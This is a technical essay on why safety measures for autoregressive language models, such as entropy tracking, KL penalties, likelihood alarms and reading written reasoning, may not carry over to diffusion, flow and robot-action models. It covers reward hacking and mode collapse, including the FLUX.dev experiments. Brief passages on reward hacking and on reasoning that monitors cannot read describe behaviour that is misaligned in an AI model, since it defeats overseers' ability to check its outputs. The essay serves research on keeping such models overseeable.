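# Why safety measures built for language models can fail in diffusion, flow and robot-action models

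## How the models generate, and which measures depend on it

A generative model is a program that learns from many examples to produce new ones of the same kind, such as sentences, pictures or the movements of a robot arm. Most large language models are autoregressive, which means they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the tokens already written. Most image generators are diffusion or flow models, which start from random noise and refine the whole picture over a series of steps. For years this approach did poorly on text. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) places the turning point in 2024, when small text diffusion models began to match autoregressive ones in quality.

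The difference matters for safety because the usual tools for monitoring and restraining language models were developed for autoregressive ones. Developers track how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are, penalise the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, treat the probability it assigns to a text as a sign of how familiar the text is, and read the reasoning it writes before it answers. The day after Google introduced the text diffusion model Gemini Diffusion in May 2025, a newcomer to the forum LessWrong asked, "Which AI Safety techniques will be ineffective against diffusion models?" The asker mainly wanted to know whether anyone could still monitor written reasoning, or whether the half-finished states would be "too incoherent to monitor". One commenter guessed that such monitoring would not transfer well, but disclaimed any deep technical knowledge.

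A better answer needs some probability theory, most of it elementary.

### Autoregressive models

Write a text as a sequence of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_L$, and let $x_{<i}$ stand for everything before position $i$. The probability of the whole text is then

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(x_i\mid x_{<i}).$$

This identity holds for any distribution over sequences. An autoregressive model is special because its network outputs every factor directly. At each position, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. If it gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the probability of the text is exactly their product, 0.1.

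Multiplying thousands of small probabilities soon gives a number too small for a computer to represent, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. The sum is the text's log-likelihood, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The log-likelihood of the three-token text is about −2.3 nats. To get perplexity, which is easier to picture, practitioners divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, change the sign and exponentiate. The perplexity of this text is 2.15, as if the model had been choosing among slightly more than two equally likely tokens at each position.

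Token entropy measures how undecided the model is before it chooses:

$$H_i=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{<i})\log p(v\mid x_{<i}),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Four equally likely tokens give 1.39 nats. If one of the four has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy falls to 0.17. These entropies also add up. Sum them along a text, average over the texts the model writes, and the result is the entropy of the distribution over whole texts. A developer who sees token entropy sink towards zero during training therefore knows that the finished texts are becoming less varied, without having to compare any two of them.

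KL divergence compares two models. For a trained model $p$ and a frozen reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, usually the pretrained one, it is the average log-ratio of their probabilities over texts that the trained model writes:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence between the two models is zero when their output distributions match and increases as they diverge. Like entropy, it splits into token-level terms, so a developer can estimate it by sampling texts and running both networks on them.

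Its main use is as a leash. After pretraining, developers often train a model by reinforcement learning to raise a reward $r(x)$, a score for how good an answer is. Pushed hard enough, the model finds answers that score well without being good, which is reward hacking. The standard remedy is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for distance:

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

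with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. The best possible $p$ has a closed form, known as the exponential tilt:

$$p^{*}(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $p_{\text{ref}}=Z\,p^{*}e^{-r/\beta}$ into the objective. The reward terms cancel and what remains is $\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^{*})$, which is largest when $p$ equals $p^{*}$.

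Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, and one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta=0.5$, the better answer's probability rises to 88%. With $\beta=0.1$, it rises above 99.99%. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

This algebra is not specific to tokens. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the same objective and the same tilt for image generators, with $p$ now the distribution of finished images. The difficulty is in computing $p(x)$.

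### Probability and density

Part of the problem comes from the type of output, regardless of how the model generates it. Each token comes from a finite list, so it can have a nonzero probability. Pixel brightness and the angle of a robot's elbow are continuous, so any exact value has probability zero. These values have a probability density instead, meaning probability per degree or per unit of brightness, and the density changes when the unit changes.

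The entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the unit of measurement. If a length is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 metre, its density is 1 per metre and its entropy is $\log 1 = 0$. In centimetres, the same length ranges from 0 to 100, so its density is 0.01 per centimetre and its entropy is $\log 100$, about 4.6 nats. In kilometres, the density is 1,000 per kilometre and the entropy is about −6.9 nats. The length is equally uncertain in all three units, so zero entropy does not mean certainty and a negative value can be correct. Any alarm threshold on entropy therefore holds only for the unit in which it was set.

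Log-densities shift in the same way, and the shift grows with the number of dimensions. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image consists of 786,432 numbers. Rescaling them from a 0–1 range to a 0–255 range lowers the log-density of every such image by about 4.4 million nats.

KL divergence does not depend on the choice of units. A second distribution, uniform on the first half metre, has a density of 2 per metre against 1 for the original, so the log-ratio is $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. In centimetres the densities are 0.02 and 0.01, but the ratio is still 2. Any invertible change of units, even a nonlinear one, multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. A KL penalty on images or robot movements is therefore unit-free, while entropy and raw likelihood are not.

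### Image models: noise, velocity and two kinds of sampler

Training a flow model begins with a real image $x_0$ and a random one $\epsilon$, whose pixels come from a bell curve. Mix them in proportion to a time $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon.$$

The mixture is the clean image $x_0$ at $t=0$ and pure noise $\epsilon$ at $t=1$, and it moves between them in a straight line with velocity $\epsilon-x_0$. The network learns by least squares to predict this velocity from only the mixture and the time. Many different images could have produced the same mixture, so the network's best prediction is the average velocity over all of them.

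To make a new image, the sampler runs this process in reverse, starting from fresh noise. At each step, the network predicts the velocity at the current position, and the sampler takes a small step in the opposite direction, until it reaches $t=0$. Early steps determine the rough layout, because the predicted velocity is still an average over many candidate images, and later steps determine the detail.

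A deterministic sampler adds no noise after the start, so the starting noise determines the outcome. A random sampler adds a little new noise at every step and adjusts the drift to compensate, so the same starting noise can lead to many different images. According to Passaro and colleagues, diffusion models typically use random samplers and flow models use deterministic ones, though the two formulations are nearly interchangeable.

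The sampler determines which probabilities can be computed. With the random sampler, each step is a draw from a bell curve with a known centre and width. The density of one complete sampling path, from the starting noise through every intermediate state to the finished image, is therefore an exact product of the densities along it, much like the product over tokens in a language model. The density of the image alone requires adding up the densities of the infinitely many paths that could have ended there. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) derives the likelihood as this integral. Nobody can evaluate it for a real image model.

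With the deterministic sampler, an image's density can in principle be computed exactly. Each image traces back to one starting noise, and its log-density equals the log-density of that noise plus the integral, along the path, of the divergence of the velocity field, which measures how fast the flow spreads nearby points apart. But an exact divergence takes about one extra pass of differentiation per dimension at every step, so nobody computes it for 786,432 dimensions. Random estimates of the divergence take less computation but are noisier, and the step size adds further error. Passaro and colleagues treat the likelihood of a finished sample as intractable for the whole class of models, which fairly describes working practice.

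### The evidence lower bound

Training still needs some stand-in for the likelihood, and the usual one is the ELBO. Let $z$ be the path that led to $x$. Choose any convenient distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over paths; then

$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\log p(x,z)-\log q(z\mid x)\right].$$

The right-hand side can be estimated from a few random paths, because the probability of each path is computable. It is below the true value by exactly the KL divergence from $q(z\mid x)$ to the model's own distribution over the paths that end in $x$. In other kinds of model that use this bound, developers train $q$ to reduce this gap. In a diffusion model, $q$ is the fixed process that adds noise to data, so it can't be trained to reduce the gap.

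For example, suppose a model fills in a two-token text in either order with equal chance. It would produce a certain text with probability 0.4 going left to right and 0.1 going right to left. A trained network can be inconsistent in this way. The true probability of the text is the average, 0.25. The bound averages the logarithms instead, which gives a lower probability, 0.2.

For image and flow models, the bound equals the negative of the training loss on the sample, up to a constant, when the time steps are suitably weighted. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that this estimate is practical because it works with any sampler and needs only the finished sample, whereas estimates along the path require storing all the intermediate states.

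### Text diffusion

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words because words are discrete, so most text diffusion models use one of two substitutes.

The first is masking. Training blanks out each token of a text with probability $t$, and the network learns to fill in the blanks from the visible tokens on both sides. Generation starts from a sequence of all blanks. The network predicts a token for every blank, the sampler keeps a few of the predictions (typically the most confident), and the process repeats on the partly filled text. A plain masked model never revises a token once the sampler has kept it, so developers often let the sampler blank out some of the kept tokens for the network to predict again.

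The second substitute replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. Generation then starts from random tokens, and every position can change until the end. Google's DiffusionGemma generates text this way in blocks of 256 tokens, taking at most 48 steps per block and about 12 on average, according to the DiffusionGemma Team's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026).

Both kinds get their speed from settling many tokens in one pass, but the model draws each token independently of the others drawn in the same step. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", which can result when one position is drawn from "she sells" and the other from "they sell". The per-token probabilities from one step are therefore not a factorisation of the text's probability, although they look very much like the autoregressive factorisation.

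To get the true probability of a finished text one would have to sum over every order in which the model might have filled it in. Three tokens allow six orders one at a time, or thirteen when several may appear together. For $L$ tokens there are more than $L!$, which for a paragraph is hopeless. The ELBO for masked models is simple by comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{z_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\log p_\theta(x\mid z_t)\right].$$

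The method hides a random fraction $t$ of the text to get $z_t$, then scores the network's guesses for the hidden tokens. It divides the score by $t$ so that lightly and heavily masked versions count alike, and averages the results.

Researchers disagree about how tight this bound is. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) treats it as empirically tight, while Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) call it loose in *DUEL*. Their second objection seems to me indisputable. The bound assumes that the model fills positions in random order, but the leading masked models pick positions by a fixed rule such as "most confident first", so the bound applies to a sampler that hardly anyone runs.

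A fixed rule also makes it possible to compute a text's exact probability. If the rule always picks the same positions given the same visible text, only one order could have produced a given text, so the enormous sum over orders reduces to a single term. To score a text, Turok and colleagues replay generation, reveal the true token wherever the rule points, and add up the log-probabilities. This takes as many passes as generating the text would. On held-out web text, one small masked model has a perplexity of at most 22.98 by the bound and 21.86 by exact replay, against 17.54 for a comparable autoregressive model. The gap between the first two figures reflects both slack in the bound and the change of sampler, so it doesn't show how tight the bound is for random order. The gap is only 0.05 nats per token, but over a thousand tokens it adds up to 50 nats, a factor of about $10^{21}$ in the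 probability of the text. The choice of score also affects how a model ranks answers. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, replay raised the accuracy of LLaDA-8B, an open masked model, by up to 9.7 points.

Replay works only if each position is filled once and never changed. It does not cover random-token models, or masked models that re-mask and regenerate their own tokens, so researchers normally use the likelihood bound for those. These bounds are a poor way to compare different kinds of model. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained several kinds at 1.7 billion parameters and found that a random-token model did best on grade-school mathematics after fine-tuning, even though its perplexity bound was worse than the others'. Instead of using the model's own likelihood, many researchers have a separate autoregressive model score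 its texts. The essay *Continuous diffusion language models* warns that these scores inherit the scoring model's blind spots.

Most current diffusion language models are partly autoregressive. They write one block of tokens at a time by diffusion and freeze each block before starting the next. The probability of a long text is therefore exactly the product of its blocks' probabilities, each conditioned on the earlier blocks, and only the probability within a block is hard to compute. Block sizes run from 16 tokens in NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion to 256 in DiffusionGemma. Nemotron Diffusion can also write purely autoregressively. That mode gives exact probabilities, but for a different distribution from the one its diffusion mode samples, even though both modes use the same weights.

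Text diffusion models are now commercial products as well as research subjects. Inception released Mercury 3, its latest commercial model, on 19 October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model generates 1,068 tokens per second and matches or exceeds the quality of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two autoregressive models built for speed. Models with downloadable weights include DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, the LLaDA family (8 to 100 billion parameters) and Nemotron Diffusion (3 to 35 billion). *Sumi 墨* (Ye, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) added an open random-token model trained from scratch. Gemini Diffusion, which prompted the forum question, was still an experimental demo in August 2026. Kuleshov and colleagues note that nobody has yet trained a text diffusion model with the parameters, computing power and data of the frontier autoregressive models.

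### Robot policies

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs movements. In a common design, a large pretrained network processes the images and words, and a smaller network attached to it, the action head, produces the motor commands. A flow-based action head works like an image flow model but refines a short stretch of movement instead of a picture.

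If the stretch covers 50 moments for an arm with seven joints, it contains 350 numbers. The head draws 350 random numbers and, using the camera images and the instruction, follows the learned velocity field for a few steps to turn them into joint positions. The robot moves through some or all of these positions, takes new pictures and starts again.

Because a movement has so few dimensions, engineers can compute its exact density under the deterministic sampler with 350 differentiation passes per step instead of hundreds of thousands. This is feasible when they analyse a recording afterwards, but probably too slow inside a control loop. The result is still a density, so its value depends on the units. Switching the joint angles from radians to degrees lowers the log-density of every such movement by about 1,417 nats. Robot policies that cut each movement into tokens and generate them autoregressively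 keep exact probabilities, but they have to round the movements.

### The sampling path and the sample

In an autoregressive model, the state at each step of sampling is the sequence of tokens so far. After three tokens, for example, the state is the first three tokens. The finished token sequence therefore contains every state the model passed through, although the text alone may not be enough to recover them, because the same string can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way. Anything a developer measures along the sampling path is thus also a measurement of the output.

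This identity does not hold for diffusion. Many paths can lead to the same sample, and the sample does not show which one the model took. Suppose two masked models always write "red sunset". Model A is equally likely to fill in either word first, while model B starts with "red" nine times in ten. Each model's output entropy is 0, and so is the KL divergence between their output distributions. Measured over paths, however, model A's entropy is 0.69 nats and the KL divergence of B from A is 0.37 nats.

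The KL divergence between paths equals the KL divergence between outputs plus the average divergence between the distributions of paths leading to a given output. The second term is never negative, so the path divergence is an upper bound on the output divergence. That term is zero in an autoregressive model, but it can be most of the total in a diffusion model with a random sampler.

Deterministic flows are a special case because each starting noise leads to one sample along one path. The individual steps involve no chance, so they have no useful entropy to measure. Two different velocity fields can also carry the same noise to the same distribution of images by different routes.

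Safety practice for language models relies on the generation path and the output being the same, and on several related assumptions about order and exact probabilities. Each of these assumptions can fail in some setting.

| Measure or method | What it takes for granted | Where the assumption is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | Varied steps mean varied outputs | Image models trained on a reward |
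| KL penalty | Distance along the path is distance between outputs | Image models trained on a reward |
| Preference and reward training | The log-probability of a finished answer is exact | Text diffusion and flow models |
| Likelihood as an alarm | Unusual inputs receive low likelihood | Models of images and other continuous data |
| Refusal training | The opening words come first and steer the rest | Text diffusion models |
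| Limits on hidden computation | Long computations pass through readable tokens | Text diffusion models |
| Reading the reasoning | Legible reasoning precedes the answer | DiffusionGemma |
| Uncertainty about actions | Choices come from a finite list with known probabilities | Robot policies with continuous actions |

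## Entropy that stays constant while image variety collapses

Token entropy became a standard measure when developers began training language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model samples many solutions to a problem, usually in mathematics or code, and a program rewards those with the right answer. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and they call the entropy of its distribution over the next step policy entropy. For a language model, this is token entropy. If the model always writes the same solution, there are no alternatives to compare, so developers take falling entropy as a sign that it has stopped exploring. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) describes entropy in the usual way, as an indicator of both the diversity of a model's responses and its capacity to explore.

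Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, turned this habit into a formula:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $R$ is the score on test problems, $H$ is the policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to the data. The quantity $e^{H}$ is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy, so the score rises in a straight line as this number shrinks. At $H=0$ only one option is left and the score reaches its ceiling, $b-a$. Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families without a KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains.

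Entropy falls when the reward goes to answers the model already tends to write, and rises when it goes to rare ones. The first case dominates in practice, so Cui and colleagues restricted updates to the tokens most responsible for the fall. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a training library's documentation of their method, reports that one version kept entropy more than ten times higher than standard training did and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2.

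Experiments published in 2025 cast doubt on the formula, although *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) still cited it as a predictable relationship in February 2026. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used an adaptive bonus to keep entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on a mathematics competition still rose, eventually passing that of a model whose entropy collapsed. In the same study, the rank correlation between entropy and average score varied across seven benchmarks, from −0.89 on a coding test to 0.63 on a test of following instructions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that lowering entropy does not by itself improve a model.

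*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, November 2026) compared six training methods on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Ranking the methods by entropy gave a different order from ranking them by accuracy. One method, GTPO, reduced entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still solved 71% of the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 77% for the best method. Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

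Part of the trouble is that token entropy mixes several kinds of variety. A model may know several proofs of a theorem, or it may know one proof and many ways to word it. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, derives a more general law,

$$b-R=a_\kappa\,e^{H/\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ depends on how many strategies are nearly as good as the best one. Setting $\kappa=1$ recovers the formula of Cui and colleagues. But $H$ is now the entropy over solution strategies, and token entropy need not follow it. In one case that Liu constructed, the entropy over strategies drops from 2.77 to 2.14, yet token entropy climbs from 6.85 to 7.27.

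Token entropy is a poor guide to benchmark scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, recommends reading entropy alongside validation results, because low entropy was sometimes a sign of productive sharpening. Entropy has been a better guide to variety in language models. Jin and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between a language model's entropy during training and the diversity of its responses, but this link fails in image models.

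### Why training cannot change the entropy of a step

Most of this work trains models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a variant of it. For each prompt, the model produces a group of samples. GRPO calculates each sample's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the sample's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes the steps that led to above-average samples more likely and the other steps less likely.

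A deterministic flow model gives GRPO nothing to adjust, because its steps have no probabilities. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) gets round this by replacing the deterministic sampler with a random one that has the same distribution at every noise level. Each denoising step then has the form

$$x'=\mu_\theta(x_t,t)+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon.$$

Here $x_t$ is the unfinished image, $x'$ is the next state, $\Delta t$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is fresh noise from a bell curve. The network, with weights $\theta$, supplies only the centre $\mu_\theta$, the point its predicted velocity leads to, corrected for the added noise. The noise level comes from a fixed schedule. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) gives it as $\sigma_t=\alpha\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where $\alpha$ is a number the developer chooses by hand.

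Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, proved in May 2026 that training cannot change the policy entropy of such a model. The proof is short. Let $s^2=\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t$ be the variance of the added noise and $d$ the number of values in the image. The log-density of a step is

$$\log p_\theta(x'\mid x_t)=-\frac{\lVert x'-\mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2s^2}-\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi s^2).$$

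The sampler made $x'$ by adding $s\epsilon$ to the centre, so the first term equals $-\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2/2$ wherever the centre is. Each of the $d$ components of $\epsilon$ has an average square of 1, so this term averages $-d/2$. Entropy is the average log-density with its sign changed:

$$H=\frac{d}{2}\left(1+\log(2\pi\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t)\right).$$

The entropy of each step does not depend on the model's weights, because training moves the centre of the bell curve but never its width, and a bell curve's entropy depends only on its width. The entropy of the whole sampling path is the sum of the entropies of the starting noise and all the steps, so it is constant too.

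Policy entropy also depends on settings the developer chooses, and doubling $\alpha$ adds $d\log 2$ to the entropy of every step. But in the ideal case, where the velocity field is exact and the steps are very small, every value of $\alpha$ gives the same distribution of finished images. So besides staying constant while image variety falls, policy entropy can rise without any gain in variety.

### A one-dimensional example

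Suppose an image consists of a single number. The starting noise $z$ comes from a standard normal distribution, and the pretrained model denoises it in one step. The network predicts a mean of +5 if $z$ is positive and −5 if $z$ is negative, and the sampler then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Half the outputs land near +5 and half near −5.

Now suppose the reward is slightly higher at +5, and training changes the network until it puts the centre at +5 for every $z$.

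| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Half near +5, half near −5 | All near +5 |
| Entropy of the step | −0.88 nats | −0.88 nats |
| Entropy of the whole path | 0.54 nats | 0.54 nats |
| Entropy of the output | −0.19 nats | −0.88 nats |

The output entropy falls by $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, as one of two equally likely options disappears. The other two entropies do not change. (The negative values are harmless, since the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its unit.)

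A language model would choose between "+5" and "−5" by sampling a token, so its token entropy would fall from 0.69 to 0 as training eliminated one of them. In the flow model, the randomness comes from the starting noise, and the weights determine which output each noise sample produces. Training can therefore map every noise sample to the same output without making any step less random.

Path entropy still includes the 0.69 nats that the outputs lost. It equals output entropy plus the uncertainty about the path that remains once the output is known. Before training, an output near +5 could only come from positive starting noise. After training, positive and negative noise are equally likely to have produced it, so the remaining uncertainty has grown by exactly 0.69 nats.

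Policy entropy stays constant here because the noise width is fixed. If a model also learns how much noise to add, as some control policies do, its policy entropy can change. It would still not reflect the collapse in this example, which happens entirely in the centres. Text diffusion models differ because each step draws tokens from learned probabilities, whose entropy can fall during training.

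### Why the images become alike

The training objective doesn't reward variety, and a model earns the highest expected reward by producing only the best-scoring image for each prompt. GRPO can also turn a tiny difference in score into a strong training signal, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If half the images in a group score 0.80 and the other half 0.81, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1.

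Suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of an image by $e^{0.1A}$, where $A$ is its advantage. The odds in favour of the better kind then grow by a factor of at least $e^{0.2}$ per round. After 20 rounds, the better kind has at least 98% of the probability, even though its reward is only 0.01 higher.

Tan and colleagues describe this pull using KL divergence. Let $p_A$ be the old model's distribution over paths, tilted by $e^{A}$. At the start of an update, following the reward gradient is the same as reducing $D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_A)$. This direction of the KL divergence penalises a model heavily for producing samples that are rare under the target, but only lightly for leaving out common ones. Researchers call this objective mode-seeking because a model can do well by covering a single peak of the target.

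Their full identity has a second term, which they interpret as a restraint that holds the model near its previous version:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\nabla_\theta\left[-D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_A)+D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{old}})\right].$$

That interpretation appears to have the sign backwards. Training maximises $J$, so a positive KL term favours moving away from the old model. Together, the two terms equal the expected advantage, which contains no restraint, and GRPO's clipping limits only the size of each update. Mode-seeking alone does not fully explain the collapse, since a perfect step would land on $p_A$, which still contains both kinds of image. Repetition explains the rest, because each round starts from the narrower distribution that the last one left. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the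 objective, and contrasts it with methods that sample outcomes in proportion to their reward.

### The FLUX.dev experiment

Tan and colleagues measured the collapse in FLUX.dev, an open flow model for images. They trained it with Flow-GRPO on 37,523 prompts. The reward was PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. They then used each trained version to generate 100 images for each of 85 prompts.

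Tan and colleagues compared images using feature encoders, mainly DINO (trained on images alone) and CLIP (trained on images with captions), because comparing pixels would reveal little about what the images depict. Their measures included the distance between the feature vectors of images made for the same prompt and the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022).

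To compute a Vendi score for $n$ images, one fills an $n$ by $n$ table with the similarity of every pair, from 0 for wholly dissimilar to 1 for identical, and divides the table by $n$. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are never negative and add up to 1, so they have an entropy just as probabilities do. The score is

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\left(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right).$$

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains the score as an effective number of distinct items. A set of a hundred identical images scores 1, and a set of a hundred completely dissimilar images scores 100. A set with fifty copies each of two completely dissimilar images scores 2, and a set of two images with a similarity of 0.5 scores 1.75. The score depends heavily on the encoder, so scores from different encoders are not comparable.

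| Version of FLUX.dev | PickScore | Aesthetic score | DINO diversity | Vendi (DINO) | Vendi (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.226 | 5.837 | 0.70 | 5.14 | 2.61 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 6.305 | 0.54 | 2.82 | 1.69 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.233 | 5.998 | 0.61 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
| Flow-GRPO with policy entropy bonus | 0.240 | 5.965 | 0.53 | 2.74 | 1.74 |
| Same bonus, computed in PickScore's feature space | 0.239 | 6.079 | 0.69 | 4.52 | 2.58 |
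| Perceptual entropy in the reward (DINO, weight 0.05) | 0.238 | 6.405 | 0.70 | 4.83 | 2.86 |
| Perceptual entropy in the reward (DINO, weight 0.10) | 0.233 | 6.195 | 0.78 | 6.72 | 5.18 |

Flow-GRPO raised the reward but made the images much more alike. Measured with DINO, the variety among a hundred images for one prompt fell from the equivalent of about five completely different pictures to fewer than three. Policy entropy stayed nearly constant, which follows from the formula. The KL penalty restored slightly less than half of the lost DINO diversity but removed more than half of the PickScore gain.

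Adding policy entropy to the objective, the standard remedy in language models, recovered no DINO diversity. Policy entropy is constant here, so its gradient is zero and an exact bonus would not have changed training. The bonus actually used lowered the aesthetic score, probably because it has to be estimated from samples and the gradient of that estimate is random noise. With DDPO, another reinforcement learning method for diffusion models, a small entropy bonus also failed to stop the images from becoming alike, and doubling its weight soon made training unstable.

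### Entropy in a feature encoder's space

Tan and colleagues propose a replacement that they call perceptual entropy. After each step, they take the state $x'$ and the centre $m$ of the step's bell curve, decode both into pixels and run both through a feature encoder. Writing $\phi$ for the decoder and encoder together, perceptual entropy is

$$H_{\text{perc}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(m)\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right]+\text{constant}.$$

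It is large when the noise added in one step changes the features a lot. Tan and colleagues' preferred method adds this quantity to each sample's reward. With DINO as the encoder and a weight of 0.05, the trained model matched the original's DINO diversity, kept about 70% of the gain in PickScore and had a higher aesthetic score than plain Flow-GRPO. Each training iteration took 1–3% longer.

Perceptual entropy differs from the entropy of the features. When a function stretches or squeezes a continuous variable, the entropy changes by the average logarithm of the stretch factor, a term Tan and colleagues deliberately leave out. If $\phi$ doubles a number, the true entropy rises by $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the perceptual entropy rises by 1.5. Rescaling an encoder's output therefore changes the strength of the bonus, so a weight chosen for one encoder may be wrong for another.

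A more serious limitation is that perceptual entropy still measures the spread around a single step's centre and does not compare images that began from different noise. In the one-dimensional example, an encoder equally sensitive near +5 and near −5 would give the same perceptual entropy before and after the collapse. On FLUX.dev, perceptual entropy fell as the reward rose, and Tan and colleagues fit the relationship with the same exponential formula that Cui and colleagues used. They observed this relationship in their own training runs, but the definition of perceptual entropy does not guarantee it elsewhere.

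One of the paper's comparisons also suggests that the encoder accounts for only part of the improvement. It added ordinary policy entropy to the reward in the same way as perceptual entropy, which was computed with PickScore's encoder. DINO diversity was 0.54 for plain Flow-GRPO, 0.61 with policy entropy and 0.66 with perceptual entropy, so more than half of the improvement came without an encoder. For an individual sample, the policy entropy term is just the squared size of the random noise, so adding it to the reward may have helped merely by blurring the differences that GRPO was amplifying.

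Another worry is that a model trained with PickScore as both reward and encoder could learn to vary whatever PickScore is sensitive to. The results with other encoders are fairly reassuring, because variety that appears under an encoder not used in training is less likely to be an artefact of one encoder. Training with DINO's features raised the Vendi score under CLIP from 1.69 to 2.86, and training with PickScore's features raised the score under DINO from 2.82 to 4.10.

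The paper's overall scores are less informative because they depend on which models are in the table. Tan and colleagues rescale each measure so that the worst model in a table gets 0 and the best gets 1, then average quality with diversity. The untrained FLUX.dev therefore scores 0.195 in one table and 0.285 in another for identical images. Qwen-Image, a competing model, gets a diversity score of 0.000, which means only that it came last on every diversity measure in its table.

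In a blind comparison, 20 volunteers judged 20 pairs of image sets, giving 100 judgements on each question. They found the images from the model trained with perceptual entropy more diverse than those from Flow-GRPO in 82% of judgements and preferred them overall in 64%. On image quality, 43% of judgements favoured Flow-GRPO and 38% favoured the new method. The sample is small, and the volunteers were graduate students and researchers who knew the field, but their judgements of diversity do not depend on any encoder.

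## Distance from the reference model: penalising the path instead of the images

The KL penalty restored less than half of the lost variety on FLUX.dev. One likely reason is that the penalty for image models measures how far the sampling paths have moved rather than how far the images have moved, and the two distances can be very different.

### What the penalty does in language models

Developers of language models expect a KL penalty to limit reward hacking and to preserve abilities that the reward ignores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested the first expectation. They trained models against one reward model, the proxy, and scored them with another, the "gold" model, which stood in for real preferences. As the trained models moved away from their starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization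 in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve as

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the size of the proxy and of its training set. The same curve also fitted methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic fit.

The gain peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and falls to zero at $e$ times that distance. Because $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, this happens when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its best value. The best value depends on the proxy, so no single KL budget is right for every training run. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the budget should depend on the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy.

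In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty let models reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not a measurably higher gold score. KL divergence was useful for deciding when to stop training, and the penalty acted roughly like early stopping.

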